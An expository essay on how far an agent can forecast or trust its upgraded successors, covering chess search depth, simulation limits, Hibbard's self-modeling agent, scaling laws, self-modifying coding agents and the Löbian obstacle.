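In chess, for example, a typical position has around 30 legal moves, as Shannon (1950) noted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He described a player that tries every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and scores each final position by features such as the pieces left on the board. The player then works backward, assuming that White chooses the highest available score at each turn and Black the lowest.

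If each player's turn counts as one move, a search of depth 4 reaches $30^4 = 810{,}000$ final positions. A search of depth 6 reaches $30^6 = 729$ million, or 900 times as many.

| Depth | Final positions | Time at 810,000 positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | 1 second |
| 6 | 729 million | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 9 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 23 years |

The player that searches to depth 6 can find out what the depth-4 player would choose by also running a depth-4 search, which adds about a tenth of one percent to its work. The depth-4 player would have to do 900 times its normal work to find out what the depth-6 player would choose.

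Two players that search to different depths may well choose different moves. In Shannon's scoring, a queen is worth 9 and a pawn 1. Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. A player that looks one move ahead sees a gain of 1 and takes it. A player that looks two moves ahead sees Black recapture, for a net loss of 8, and leaves the pawn alone. The second player can work out that the first would take the pawn, but the first can't find the second's reason for leaving it, because its search stops before the recapture.

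The table also shows how long prediction would take in the commenter's chain of upgrades, where a depth-4 player becomes a depth-6 player, which builds a depth-8 player, which builds a depth-10 player. The original would need 23 years to work out one move of the depth-10 player, so it would do better to wait for that player to be built and get the move from it.

These figures hold only for a search that examines everything. Standard methods skip lines of play that cannot affect the result, and so find the same move with much less work. A program can also ignore moves that look bad, at some risk. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* describes this second approach, which Shannon thought a strong machine would need. A selective player that looked at only 5 moves in each position would reach 15,625 final positions in a search of depth 6, about 2% of what the exhaustive depth-4 player examines.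 The chess example shows how much computation simulation takes by the obvious method, but unlike the time hierarchy theorem, it doesn't show that there is no quicker one.

### An agent of the same size

The successor may be no larger than the agent, or may simply be the agent itself a little later. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain a complete copy of its own code, calculate with it and run it, even though simulating oneself seems to lead to the endless regress that reflective oracles avoid.

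Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, considers a universe that a computer could simulate and that contains a computer able to run any program, with memory that can always be extended. He uses Kleene's theorem to prove that, for any future moment, this computer could run a program that would eventually output the state of the whole universe at that moment, including the computer's own state. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions.

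Wolpert proves that a computer simulating the universe that contains it cannot finish until after the moment it is simulating. If it had finished by then, its memory at that moment would contain a description of everything in the universe, including that memory. The description would be longer than the memory that holds it, which is impossible.

In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer avoids the endless nesting by copying the initial state of its surroundings and then doing nothing but count until the chosen moment. Its own state at that moment is easy to write down. It then works out what its surroundings were doing in the meantime. Wolpert admits that this looks like a mild form of cheating, but he shows that the computer can also proceed in stages, reconstructing one past moment after another as time goes on.

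An agent with a deadline gets little use from simulating itself. If it must act at step 1,000 and needs ten steps to simulate one of its own, it will have simulated only its first hundred steps by the deadline. The simulation would reach the decision at about step 10,000, long after the agent had made it.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, makes this point about decisions in general. He considers deciders that must answer yes or no within a time limit $T$, with silence counting as no, and uses the diagonal argument to prove that any general method for predicting their decisions must sometimes take longer than $T$. In his words, it is less efficient "to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." *Free agency and determinism* (2021) restates the argument and notes that a program that predicts every such decision does exist, but is too slow to be useful to the decider.

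An agent can get around this if it knows the situation beforehand. It can decide today what it would do tomorrow, which is as good as a prediction if its program stays the same and it receives no new information. A successor with the same program and the same capacity is therefore predictable in any situation the agent has time to think through. If the situation comes as a surprise, the agent can find out what it will do only by doing it.

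### How long a forecaster must be

So far the obstacle has been a lack of time. Legg considers a predictor with unlimited time, memory and data, and finds that the length of its program still matters. He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Suppose a predictor is 1,000 bits long, and the instructions for running it and reversing its answers take another 50. Together they make a 1,050-bit program that prints a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time. The predictor therefore can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,050. In general, a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least $n$ minus a constant.

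A simple program can still predict some complex ones. Legg gives the example of a long random string followed by zeros forever. The sequence can be arbitrarily complex, but a program that always predicts 0 will make no mistakes after the random part ends. Likewise, a successor with a vast program may settle into a routine that a very simple observer could learn.

Legg's results also suggest that length is not the main obstacle to predicting a real successor. He proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence that some program prints in fewer than $2^n$ steps for the first $n$ symbols, once $n is large enough. The actions of a machine that spends a fixed time on each decision, in a world that is just as easy to simulate, fall well within this limit. But after $n$ symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. With 50 symbols, that is about $5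 \times 10^{30}$ steps, which would take 160,000 years on a machine that runs $10^{18}$ steps per second. The predictor also can't find a million-bit program before it has seen a million symbols.

A short forecasting program might therefore learn to predict a successor's behavior if it had unlimited time. But Legg points out that his bound also holds for measures of complexity that include time or memory, so the difficulty returns when the forecaster is limited to realistic resources.

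### Which upgrades an agent can forecast

How far an agent can see past an upgrade depends a great deal on what changes.

A successor that differs only in speed is the easiest to predict. If a chess program always searches to depth 4, doubling the speed of its processor halves the time it takes and leaves every move the same. The original program can therefore predict the faster version's move in any position by choosing a move itself. This no longer works if the program searches until its time runs out, because extra speed then means extra search, or if the environment changes while the agent computes. A faster robot, for example, acts more often and so meets situations that the slower one would never have reached.

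When the upgrade adds more search, the agent knows its successor's program, and the problem is the amount of computation needed to run it. At 15 minutes per move, the depth-4 player could work out 96 of the depth-6 player's moves in a day. That is far too few to follow every game, but it could be a useful sample.

A successor with more memory can be harder to simulate than a faster one, because running for longer may not make up for a lack of memory. A machine with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, and a machine with 20 bits has more than a million, so the smaller machine can't record which state the larger one is in. The space hierarchy theorem, a version of the diagonal argument, shows that machines with more memory can solve more problems, just as machines with more time can. The successor may also act on something the agent has forgotten, for example if the agent remembers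 its last 100 percepts and the successor will remember 1,000. External storage helps with both problems, because the agent can use it to keep old records and do calculations.

A successor with a larger hypothesis class may differ from the current agent only in searching for longer. In the toy example, the agent limited to 11-bit programs doesn't consider program B a possible environment. Given more time, though, it could still run its 12-bit successor's procedure and find that the successor would go right. But if engineers are going to add a library of hypotheses that the agent has never seen, the agent can't run its successor's procedure in advance.

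An agent also can't always prove how much a larger class would cover. Legg shows that beyond some $n$, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of logic and machine, it is impossible to prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$. Such predictors exist, but an agent that accepts only upgrades with such a proof would have to reject them all. If an agent inside the world is too small to hold a full model of it, as *Embedded Agency* argues, the successor's class will also leave out the true world.

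An agent that replaces its algorithm may or may not be able to simulate its successor in advance. If it already has the new code and the code needs little compute, it can run it. The exhaustive depth-4 player, for example, could run the selective depth-6 player about fifty times within its normal compute budget. But it could then play like its successor without any more capacity, by copying the successor's moves. In general, if an agent can simulate an upgrade in full at the speed it has to act, the upgrade doesn't let it do anything new.

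If the successor is instead meant to discover and install a better planning method that nobody has found yet, the agent can't predict the resulting actions by simulation without making the discovery itself. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for the commenter's chain of $N$ upgrades, because each version would rely on discoveries that the earlier ones hadn't made.

### Where the asymmetry fails

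The proofs concern exact actions in the worst case, and most successors aren't trying to defy a forecast. An example from Lloyd's own life shows why his theorem shouldn't be read too broadly. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would because she had seen him order before, so she didn't need to simulate his brain.

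Lloyd's theorem shows only that no general method can predict every decision with less effort than the decider puts in, so he goes too far when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. An agent might forecast most of a larger successor's actions by assuming that the successor will do what the agent would do. Its forecasts would be wrong mainly where the extra capacity makes a difference, which are the cases that make the upgrade worth having.

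An observer who cannot predict an agent's actions may still be able to predict their results. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, whom one can expect to win without knowing his moves. Writers on AI call this combination of unpredictable actions and predictable results Vingean uncertainty. For chess programs, comparing ratings at different search depths can measure how much deeper search improves play.

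A weaker successor can also be unpredictable if it learns the forecast. If the agent leaves its note on the table instead of in an envelope, even a successor that has lost almost all its capacity can read the word "left" and go right. A few lines of deterministic code are enough for this. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* likewise makes the point that machines built to defy predictions can be deterministic. The larger successor in the envelope game had to use its extra capacity to reconstruct the forecast, but the smaller one only has to read it. The agent can therefore rely on its simulation of a reduced successor only if it keeps the result to itself.

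Irregular damage, such as radiation flipping bits at random, is another exception. If radiation flips 10 bits somewhere in a program of a million bits, about $3 \times 10^{53}$ different programs could result, far too many for the agent to run. A doubling of processor speed is much easier to forecast, even though it is a gain and the radiation damage is a loss.

At the other extreme, some simple, closed domains have a known best play. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. To tell who is winning, Shannon writes the size of each pile in binary, one above the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is in a losing position. Otherwise, that player can force a win.

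With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3, the only move that leaves an even number of ones in every column. A small agent that knows this rule can therefore predict the next move of any perfect player, however much computing power that player has. When a position has several winning moves, the agent can predict only that its successor will choose one of them and win.

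In some parts of chess, a more capable successor has little room to improve. Shannon mentions a machine from 1914 that played the endgame of king and rook against king and always forced checkmate. A successor might do it in fewer moves, but it couldn't win more often. Chess as a whole also has a perfect way to play, since the game must end after finitely many moves. Shannon imagined that two players who had worked it out would draw for colors, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. Real players are far from this, because he estimated that a machine checking a million variations per second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

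## Forecasting the value of an upgrade from past performance

A depth-4 chess player has no practical way to work out a depth-10 player's moves, but it can see from old match results that players that search deeper usually win. That may be all it needs to know before paying for a faster processor. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard designed an agent that judges upgrades in roughly this way. It estimates an action's value from how its past actions turned out, without trying to work out what its successor will do.

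### Why the agent looks back

Hibbard argues that an agent can't use its limited resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, because it has to respond to the environment before it could finish. This is the time problem from the envelope game, so it matters less to an agent with plenty of time before the upgrade.

In his book, Hibbard gives another reason, which holds even without a deadline. An agent can't evaluate a more accurate model of the world by looking ahead with its current model, so it has to rely on its history. In the toy example, the 11-bit agent calculates that the upgrade would be harmful, and more computing time wouldn't change that result. But the record of fifty earlier games contradicts the calculation, and Hibbard's agent relies on the record.

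Planning ahead also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations stay the same. The formula cannot represent an action that adds a camera or damages the agent's memory.

Even an agent with unlimited resources has to learn a better model of the world from its history, but it has no reason to change how it chooses actions. Hibbard proves that such an agent never changes its policy, provided that it would do so only for a strict improvement and that the environment can't tamper with the agent.

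### How the self-modeling agent works

The agent maximizes utility, a number $u$ between 0 and 1 that it assigns to each history and that plays the part of reward. In cycle $t$ it goes back over its past and gives every action $a_i$ an observed value:

$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The sum adds up the utility from cycle $i$ until now, and $\gamma$ discounts later cycles. Some consequences of the action still lie in the future, so the division scales the total up to what it would be if things went on at the same average level forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady utility of 0.5 gives an observed value of 5, whether the action was two cycles ago or two hundred. (Hibbard also rounds each value to one of a finite list of numbers.)

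Suppose the agent has had a utility of 0.5 per cycle and buys memory in cycle 4. The price lowers its utility to 0.4 in that cycle, and the extra memory raises it to 0.7 from then on.

| Calculated after cycle | Utility in that cycle | Observed value of the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| (in the limit) | 0.7 | 6.7 |

Right after the purchase, the upgrade looks worse than carrying on as before, which was worth 5. The agent recalculates the values every cycle, so its estimate of the upgrade improves as the benefits arrive.

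Next, the agent writes the observed values into its history beside the observations:

$$h'_t = (a_1, o_1, ov_t(1), \ldots, a_t, o_t, ov_t(t))$$

It then looks for $\lambda(h'_t)$, the most probable program for this expanded history. The program has to account for the values as well as the observations, so it models the environment and the agent's success together. If utility has gone up after every memory purchase, a program that contains this rule will usually be shorter than one that lists the values separately.

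To choose its next action, the agent takes from this program the probability $\rho$ of each possible value $r$ after each available action $a$, and averages:

$$v(h_t a) = \sum_{r} \rho(ov = r \mid h'_t a)\, r$$

Suppose the program predicts that another memory purchase has a 70% chance of being worth 8 and a 30% chance of being worth 6. Its expected value is 7.4, so the agent buys if carrying on without it is certain to be worth 7.

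The agent doesn't look any further ahead than this. AIXI's formula assumes the best choice in every later cycle, and Self-AIXI predicts the choices it will actually make. Hibbard's agent needs neither, because the observed values already reflect whatever it did after its earlier purchases. It also assumes nothing about its future form, so its successor may run a different program. The version in Hibbard's book lets the sets of actions and observations grow from one cycle to the next, which allows for new motors and sensors.

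The agent uses a model to predict the performance of an agent that uses that model, which may sound circular. Hibbard replies that an agent with a limited history and limited resources only learns an approximate model of itself. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI made the idea more concrete in a January 2015 note, which Hibbard (2015) quoted in his answer. If your average score has risen significantly every time you upgraded your hardware, a model far too small to simulate the real world, including you, might still predict your score if you buy more hardware. Fallenstein saw this as a way to handle some kinds of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation one hasn't carried out.

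The design has one circular dependency. Hibbard prefers a utility function that depends on the agent's model of the world, but in this design the model depends on the observed values, which depend on utility. He removes this dependency by calculating utility from the model of an earlier cycle.

### Chess ratings

In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) takes his example of a usable trend from chess. A study D. R. Ferreira published in 2013 found an approximate relationship between how deep a chess program searches and its Elo rating, a measure of strength based on results against other players. Hibbard points out that one can use this relationship to predict how strong an improved program will be before anyone builds it.

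If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player with a lead of $D$ Elo points has an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 60 points gives an expected score of 59%, and a lead of 120 points gives 67%.

The trend itself can change, though. *The New Chess World Champion*, a University at Buffalo page written almost 18 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, reports that people once expected each doubling of speed to add 50 Elo points, but that ten years later the estimate was closer to 30. After one doubling, the difference is small, with expected scores against the unimproved program of 57% under the older estimate and 54% under the newer one. After ten doublings, the expected gains are 500 and 300 points, or scores of 95% and 85%.

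### One upgrade and a chain of upgrades

Suppose an agent's mean utility has been 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74 with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of computation. Each doubling has added 0.08, so the obvious forecast for 16 units is 0.82. On the same trend, 128 units would give 1.06, which is impossible because utility can't exceed 1.

The straight line must fail somewhere, but the four results don't show where. At least two other curves fit them about as well. In one, utility is the agent's expected score against a fixed opponent that was its equal at 1 unit, and each doubling adds 60 Elo points. In the other, each doubling adds 0.08 to utility until it reaches a ceiling of 0.80, perhaps because the rest depends on luck.

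| Units of computation | Straight line | 60 Elo points per doubling | Ceiling at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The forecasts differ by only 0.02 for 16 units, but by 0.12 for 128 units even if we leave out the impossible one. If we subtract 0.03 of utility per cycle for each doubling, the next doubling is worthwhile on all three curves. The one after that is still worthwhile on two of them, but if there is a ceiling, it adds nothing and the agent loses the 0.03. The agent can therefore decide on the next upgrade without knowing which curve is right, but not on several upgrades.

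Capping the straight line at 1 would remove the contradiction, but the agent would still forecast perfect results, for which it has no evidence. The commenter's upgrades were also much larger than a doubling. The first upgrade alone, from 8 units to 80, takes the straight line just past 1 and lies far outside the agent's experience.

Because of the maximum, the agent can be certain that from 0.74, no number of upgrades will add more than 0.26 per cycle. There would be no such limit for a quantity without a maximum, such as an Elo rating or a bank balance.

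Forecasting errors multiply if each version builds the next. Suppose the agent expects every successor to be twice as fast as its maker, but each is only 1.8 times as fast. The forecast for one upgrade is about 11% too high. The agent expects the tenth successor to be 1,024 times as fast as itself, but that successor is only about 357 times as fast.

An agent that upgrades one step at a time can avoid much of this by measuring the results of each upgrade and then forecasting again. Suppose utility is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. At 32 units, where the line predicts 0.90 and the ceiling 0.80, about fifty games are enough to separate the two predictions by two standard errors. At 16 units, where they predict 0.82 and 0.80, it takes about 1,500 games. The agent loses this protection if it has to commit to the whole chain of upgrades at once, or if each successor upgrades again before it has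 played enough games.

This kind of forecast is easier to make for losses than for gains. An agent with 8 units can test itself with 8, 4, 2 and 1 of them by switching off half at a time, without buying any more. To predict its performance with 3 units, it can interpolate between its results for 2 and 4, which were 0.58 and 0.66. For 16 units, it has to extrapolate. The commenter was therefore right about the asymmetry here, but it comes from what the agent has already tried. An agent that once had 16 units and lost half of them could predict the effect of getting them back just as easily.

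### What the record can hide

Switching off processors gives the agent no information about an upgrade of a new kind, such as a better planning algorithm. To forecast the value of such an upgrade, the agent needs to have seen similar ones before. Hibbard suggests that it could learn from other agents. Since shorter programs get more weight, the agent will favor one rule that explains both its own improvements and theirs.

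This is harder in the version in Hibbard's book, where the agent can choose at random so that others can't predict it. The environment receives only the resulting action, not the information that it was random, so Hibbard can no longer use one model for both observations and values. His basic formula predicts values from actions alone, which he compares to learning a video game from the score without seeing the screen. He then adds the observations back as an input to the model of values so that the agent can learn faster.

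Past upgrades may also mislead an agent whose rivals are upgrading too. Hibbard simulated a repeated game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they don't. Each player predicted the other using a lookup table that grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually got all the resources and the other could never recover. In such a game, the value of a larger table depends on the size of the opponent's, so a trend measured against a weak opponent may not hold against a strong one.

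Past gains are also hard to attribute to hardware because agents improve with experience even if their hardware stays the same. Suppose the agent in the table doubled its computation every 1,000 cycles and would have gained 0.05 in each interval from practice alone. The hardware then accounts for only 0.03 of each 0.08 gain. But a program in which hardware produces the whole gain fits this record as well as one in which practice does. Switching the new processors off for a while would distinguish the two programs, but Hibbard's agent plans with only the more probable one and so has no reason to try it. The same problem arises in chess, since *The New Chess World Champion* attributes the gains to better algorithms as well as faster machines.

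The observed values also make it harder to tell which action produced a gain. In the memory purchase example, the agent did nothing useful in cycle 3. By cycle 6, that inaction has an observed value of 5.6, because the sum includes the results of the purchase made one cycle later. The agent would need to see purchases at many different times before it could tell which action was responsible.

The self-model also requires a lot of computation. Hibbard's search for $\lambda$ may have to go through every program up to the length of the table that lists the past. If each observation takes 10 bits and each observed value another 10, adding the values doubles the length of that table and squares the number of programs. After five cycles, there are about $10^{30}$ programs instead of about $10^{15}$. Hibbard mentions deep learning as a way to approximate the calculation, and compares his agent to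 DeepMind's Atari player, which learned to estimate the value of its actions in video games. But an approximate self-model still uses some of the computing time that the agent is considering increasing.

### Scaling laws

Developers of large language models face a similar forecasting problem when they decide whether to pay for a bigger model. They can predict fairly well the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text and falls steadily with more computation, data and parameters. But they usually want to know how well the model will do at particular tasks.

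Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a simple curve connects the two. They used 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of different sizes, and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

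Sudden improvement is a particular problem for an agent that learns from past upgrades. In the noisy toy game, an agent that went from 9-bit programs to 10 and then to 11 would see no gain from the last step, because it would still find only program A. It might then reasonably conclude that longer programs don't help, even though it could find program B with 12 bits.

Lourie and colleagues also found that trends depend on details of the experiment. Three of the ten tasks they compared across two research projects showed clearly different trends. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which had used a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, one project showed no trend only because its models were too similar in pretraining loss. An agent whose past upgrades were all small could miss a real trend for the same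 reason.

The 39% is the share of tasks where the results lie close to one type of curve, not the share of forecasts that come true. A forecast can be useful even without such a close fit. The study draws on only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. Still, the study suggests that an agent shouldn't assume a smooth trend in its general ability will carry over to whatever it gets utility from.

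### Whether good agents have good descendants

Some recent systems modify themselves, so forecasts can be tested over several generations. In these systems, a coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, and it rewrites the software while the language model stays fixed. The changes are therefore mostly new methods rather than new hardware, and an agent usually can't simulate a method's effects before writing it.

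*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a well-known system of this kind, named after an earlier theoretical design that would change itself only when it could prove the change was an improvement. The newer system tests each modified agent on coding tasks and archives the results. The paper argues that a better coding score also shows a greater capacity for self-improvement, because modifying one's own code is a coding task.

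Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. For each agent in a finished run, they took the best score among its descendants and compared it with the estimate that the system had used to decide which agents to develop further. Two of the systems relied on an agent's own score. They were the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). Wang and colleagues' own system pools the successes and failures of an agent's whole line of descent. The correlations were as follows, with each estimate weighted by the number of tests behind it:

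| System | What its estimate uses | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | results of the line of descent | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 0.444 means that an agent's own score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score, and a correlation of 0.274 means that it accounts for less than a tenth. So a mediocre coder may have better descendants than a good one. Suppose one agent passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 60, while another passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 40 of 60. A system that chooses by the agents' own scores would develop the first agent, but when each agent's results are combined with its descendants', the pass rate is 40% for the first and 60% for the second.

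Wang and colleagues left the best descendant's branch out of the pooled estimate to keep the comparison fair, but the estimate's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Without the weighting, its correlation on the SWE-bench tasks is 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. An agent with more descendants has more chances of a high best score, so all of these figures partly reflect which agents each system developed. The pooled estimate also can't forecast the value of an agent's first upgrade, because the agent has no descendants yet.

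Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found one that solved 56.7%, two more tasks than the 53.3% reached by the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference in computing time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

Early gains may also be a poor guide to later ones. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, the agent SICA went from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks, with a time limit of five minutes per problem. Much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower running costs, and an agent can remove a given waste of time only once. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found no sign that better agents make better edits. The average change in score from an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten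 generations. The chance that an edit produced a working agent at all does seem to have improved, from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the initial agent did all the editing, that chance fell from 42% to 23%. The later agents were therefore better at producing working agents, but a forecast that assumed constant gains would have been too high.

A more direct test gives an old and a new improver the same starting program and compares their results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviews such tests and finds mixed results. In one system, the self-improved improver helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In another, an agent discovered by the system and one designed by people scored 0.782 and 0.780, a difference too small to show which was better.

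*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to a working version of Hibbard's idea. In its system, a forecasting program uses a language model to predict how a proposed code change will affect the agent's result on each task. If the predicted overall score, corrected for the program's usual bias, is below the present agent's score, the agent gets one chance to revise the change. The system then tests the new agent regardless of the forecast. Every few generations, the agent edits the forecasting program based on the program's past errors. The edited program replaces the old one only if it predicts the next set of results better.

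On 166 coding tasks not used in the search, the agents from this system gained a median of 13.25 percentage points over the initial agent, against 5.42 for a system without forecasts. During the search, the system scored about 46% higher on a measure that rewards finding good agents early. That lead fell to 10.9% when both systems were allowed the same amount of computation, so much of the advantage came from using more of it. An edited forecasting program predicted better than the one in use in 19 of 28 comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 4% of the time, and comparisons from the same run aren't independent, so this is modest evidence that the forecasts improve with experience.

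Xie and colleagues also report that a forecasting program that had learned from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots helped agents improve at grading mathematics. This partly addresses the worry that an agent needs past upgrades of the same kind to forecast a new one. But the system forecasts one change at a time and then measures the result, so the finding doesn't show that an agent could forecast a whole chain of changes.

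*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes choosing which changes to keep without using scores. Its agents explore a variety of changes, inspect the code, and combine the compatible parts.

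## Trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

A chess program's match record can show that deeper search wins more games, but not that a deeper-searching successor will still play to win in an untested position. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves against Kasparov, but they knew from having written the search that it chose moves by how likely they were to lead to a win.

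Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue as its main example. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose you play against Deep Blue and write down a probability for each of its legal moves before it moves. You can do this with no skill at chess. If there are 20 legal moves, you can give each 5%, and over many moves your forecasts will be well calibrated. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that draws its move at random from the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

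Suppose a chess program can win only by finding the one right move three times in a row, with 20 legal moves each time. RandomBlue wins with probability $1/20^3$, or one in 8,000. You would expect Deep Blue to win nearly every time, even though you can't find any of the right moves yourself.

The gap between Deep Blue's expected results and RandomBlue's depends on the observer's computing power. An observer who could work out the best moves would predict Deep Blue's play with near certainty, so RandomBlue, which draws its moves from that prediction, would win too. A reasoner with unlimited computing power can calculate the probability of the result from the probabilities of the moves, but a bounded reasoner needs another basis for its expectations about the result, such as knowing that Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates highest.

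The same knowledge changes what you can infer from a surprising move. Suppose you think a strange knight move has a 10% chance of winning and is otherwise a blunder. Deep Blue would play it 95% of the time if it wins and 1% of the time if it is a blunder, so you expect the move with probability 10.4%. If Deep Blue then plays it, the chance that the move wins rises to 91%. RandomBlue would play it 10.4% of the time in either case, so seeing RandomBlue play it leaves the chance at 10%.

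This is a problem for any design that values a successor by averaging over its predicted actions, as Self-AIXI's formula does. An approximate agent that can't solve the puzzle would spread its prediction over all 20 moves and conclude that a successor as good as Deep Blue wins one time in 8,000, which is really RandomBlue's chance of winning.

### The Löbian obstacle

If an agent can't list its successor's actions, it has to approve the successor by reasoning about its design. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this Vingean reflection. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual expected utility framework does not allow for it. AIXI, for example, is defined by a formula that requires computing every later action before taking the first. They instead study agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They doubt that real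 agents would act on proofs alone, but consider proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in some formal theory $T$ that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule with a theory $T'$. The agent doesn't know which action $b$ the successor will take, only that $T'$ will have proved $b$ safe. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove in $T$ that

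$$\text{for every action } b:\quad \Box_{T'}\,\text{safe}(b) \to \text{safe}(b)$$

where $\Box_{T'}\,p$ means that $T'$ proves $p$. In other words, it must prove that what $T'$ proves about safety is true.

When $T'$ is the same theory as $T$, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 gets in the way. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box p \to p$ for some statement $p$, where $\Box$ now refers to proofs in $T$. Then $T$ also proves each of the following:

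1. $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to p)$, for a suitable sentence $\psi$. Roughly, $\psi$ means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $p$". A standard lemma supplies such a sentence.
2. $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box p)$, because a proof of $\psi$ can be combined with line 1.
3. $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, because $T$ can check a proof.
4. $\Box\psi \to \Box p$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\Box\psi \to p$, from line 4 and the assumption.
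6. $\psi$, because line 5 is what $\psi$ amounts to.
7. $\Box\psi$, because lines 1 to 6 make up a proof of $\psi$.
8. $p$, from lines 5 and 7.

So $T$ can prove "if I prove $p$, then $p$ is true" only when it can prove $p$ anyway. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If $T$ could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, then $T$ could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

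The agent could therefore approve a successor that shares its theory $T$ only if it could already prove that every action is safe, including cutting its own power. A successor with a stronger theory is no easier to approve, because the stronger theory proves everything that $T$ proves, so trusting it would mean trusting $T$ as well. The agent may be able to approve a successor with a weaker theory, since set theory, for example, can prove that the theorems of ordinary arithmetic are true.

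With this approach, each successor has a weaker theory than the agent that approved it. Let $T_0$ be arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ add to $T_n$ the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that starts with $T_{10}$ can approve a successor with $T_9$, which can approve one with $T_8$, and so on until the tenth successor, which has only $T_0$.

### Strength of theory and capacity

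This resembles the rule for simulation, where an agent can run a smaller successor in advance but can't keep up with a larger one. Both rules come from diagonal arguments. But the strength of a theory is separate from the capacity of the machine that uses it:

| Successor | Can the agent simulate it in advance? | Can the agent prove its theory's conclusions true? |
|---|---|---|
| Half the processors, same theory | Yes | No |
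| Same processors, same theory | Yes, if it knows the situation beforehand | No |
| Twice the processors, same theory | Only slowly | No |
| Twice the processors, weaker theory | Only slowly | Yes, if its own theory is strong enough |

Löb's theorem blocks a general proof about a successor whether it has half as many processors as the agent or twice as many. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that gains in capacity are harder to reason about than losses. The agent can still approve the smaller successor by running it in the situations the agent expects and checking each action.

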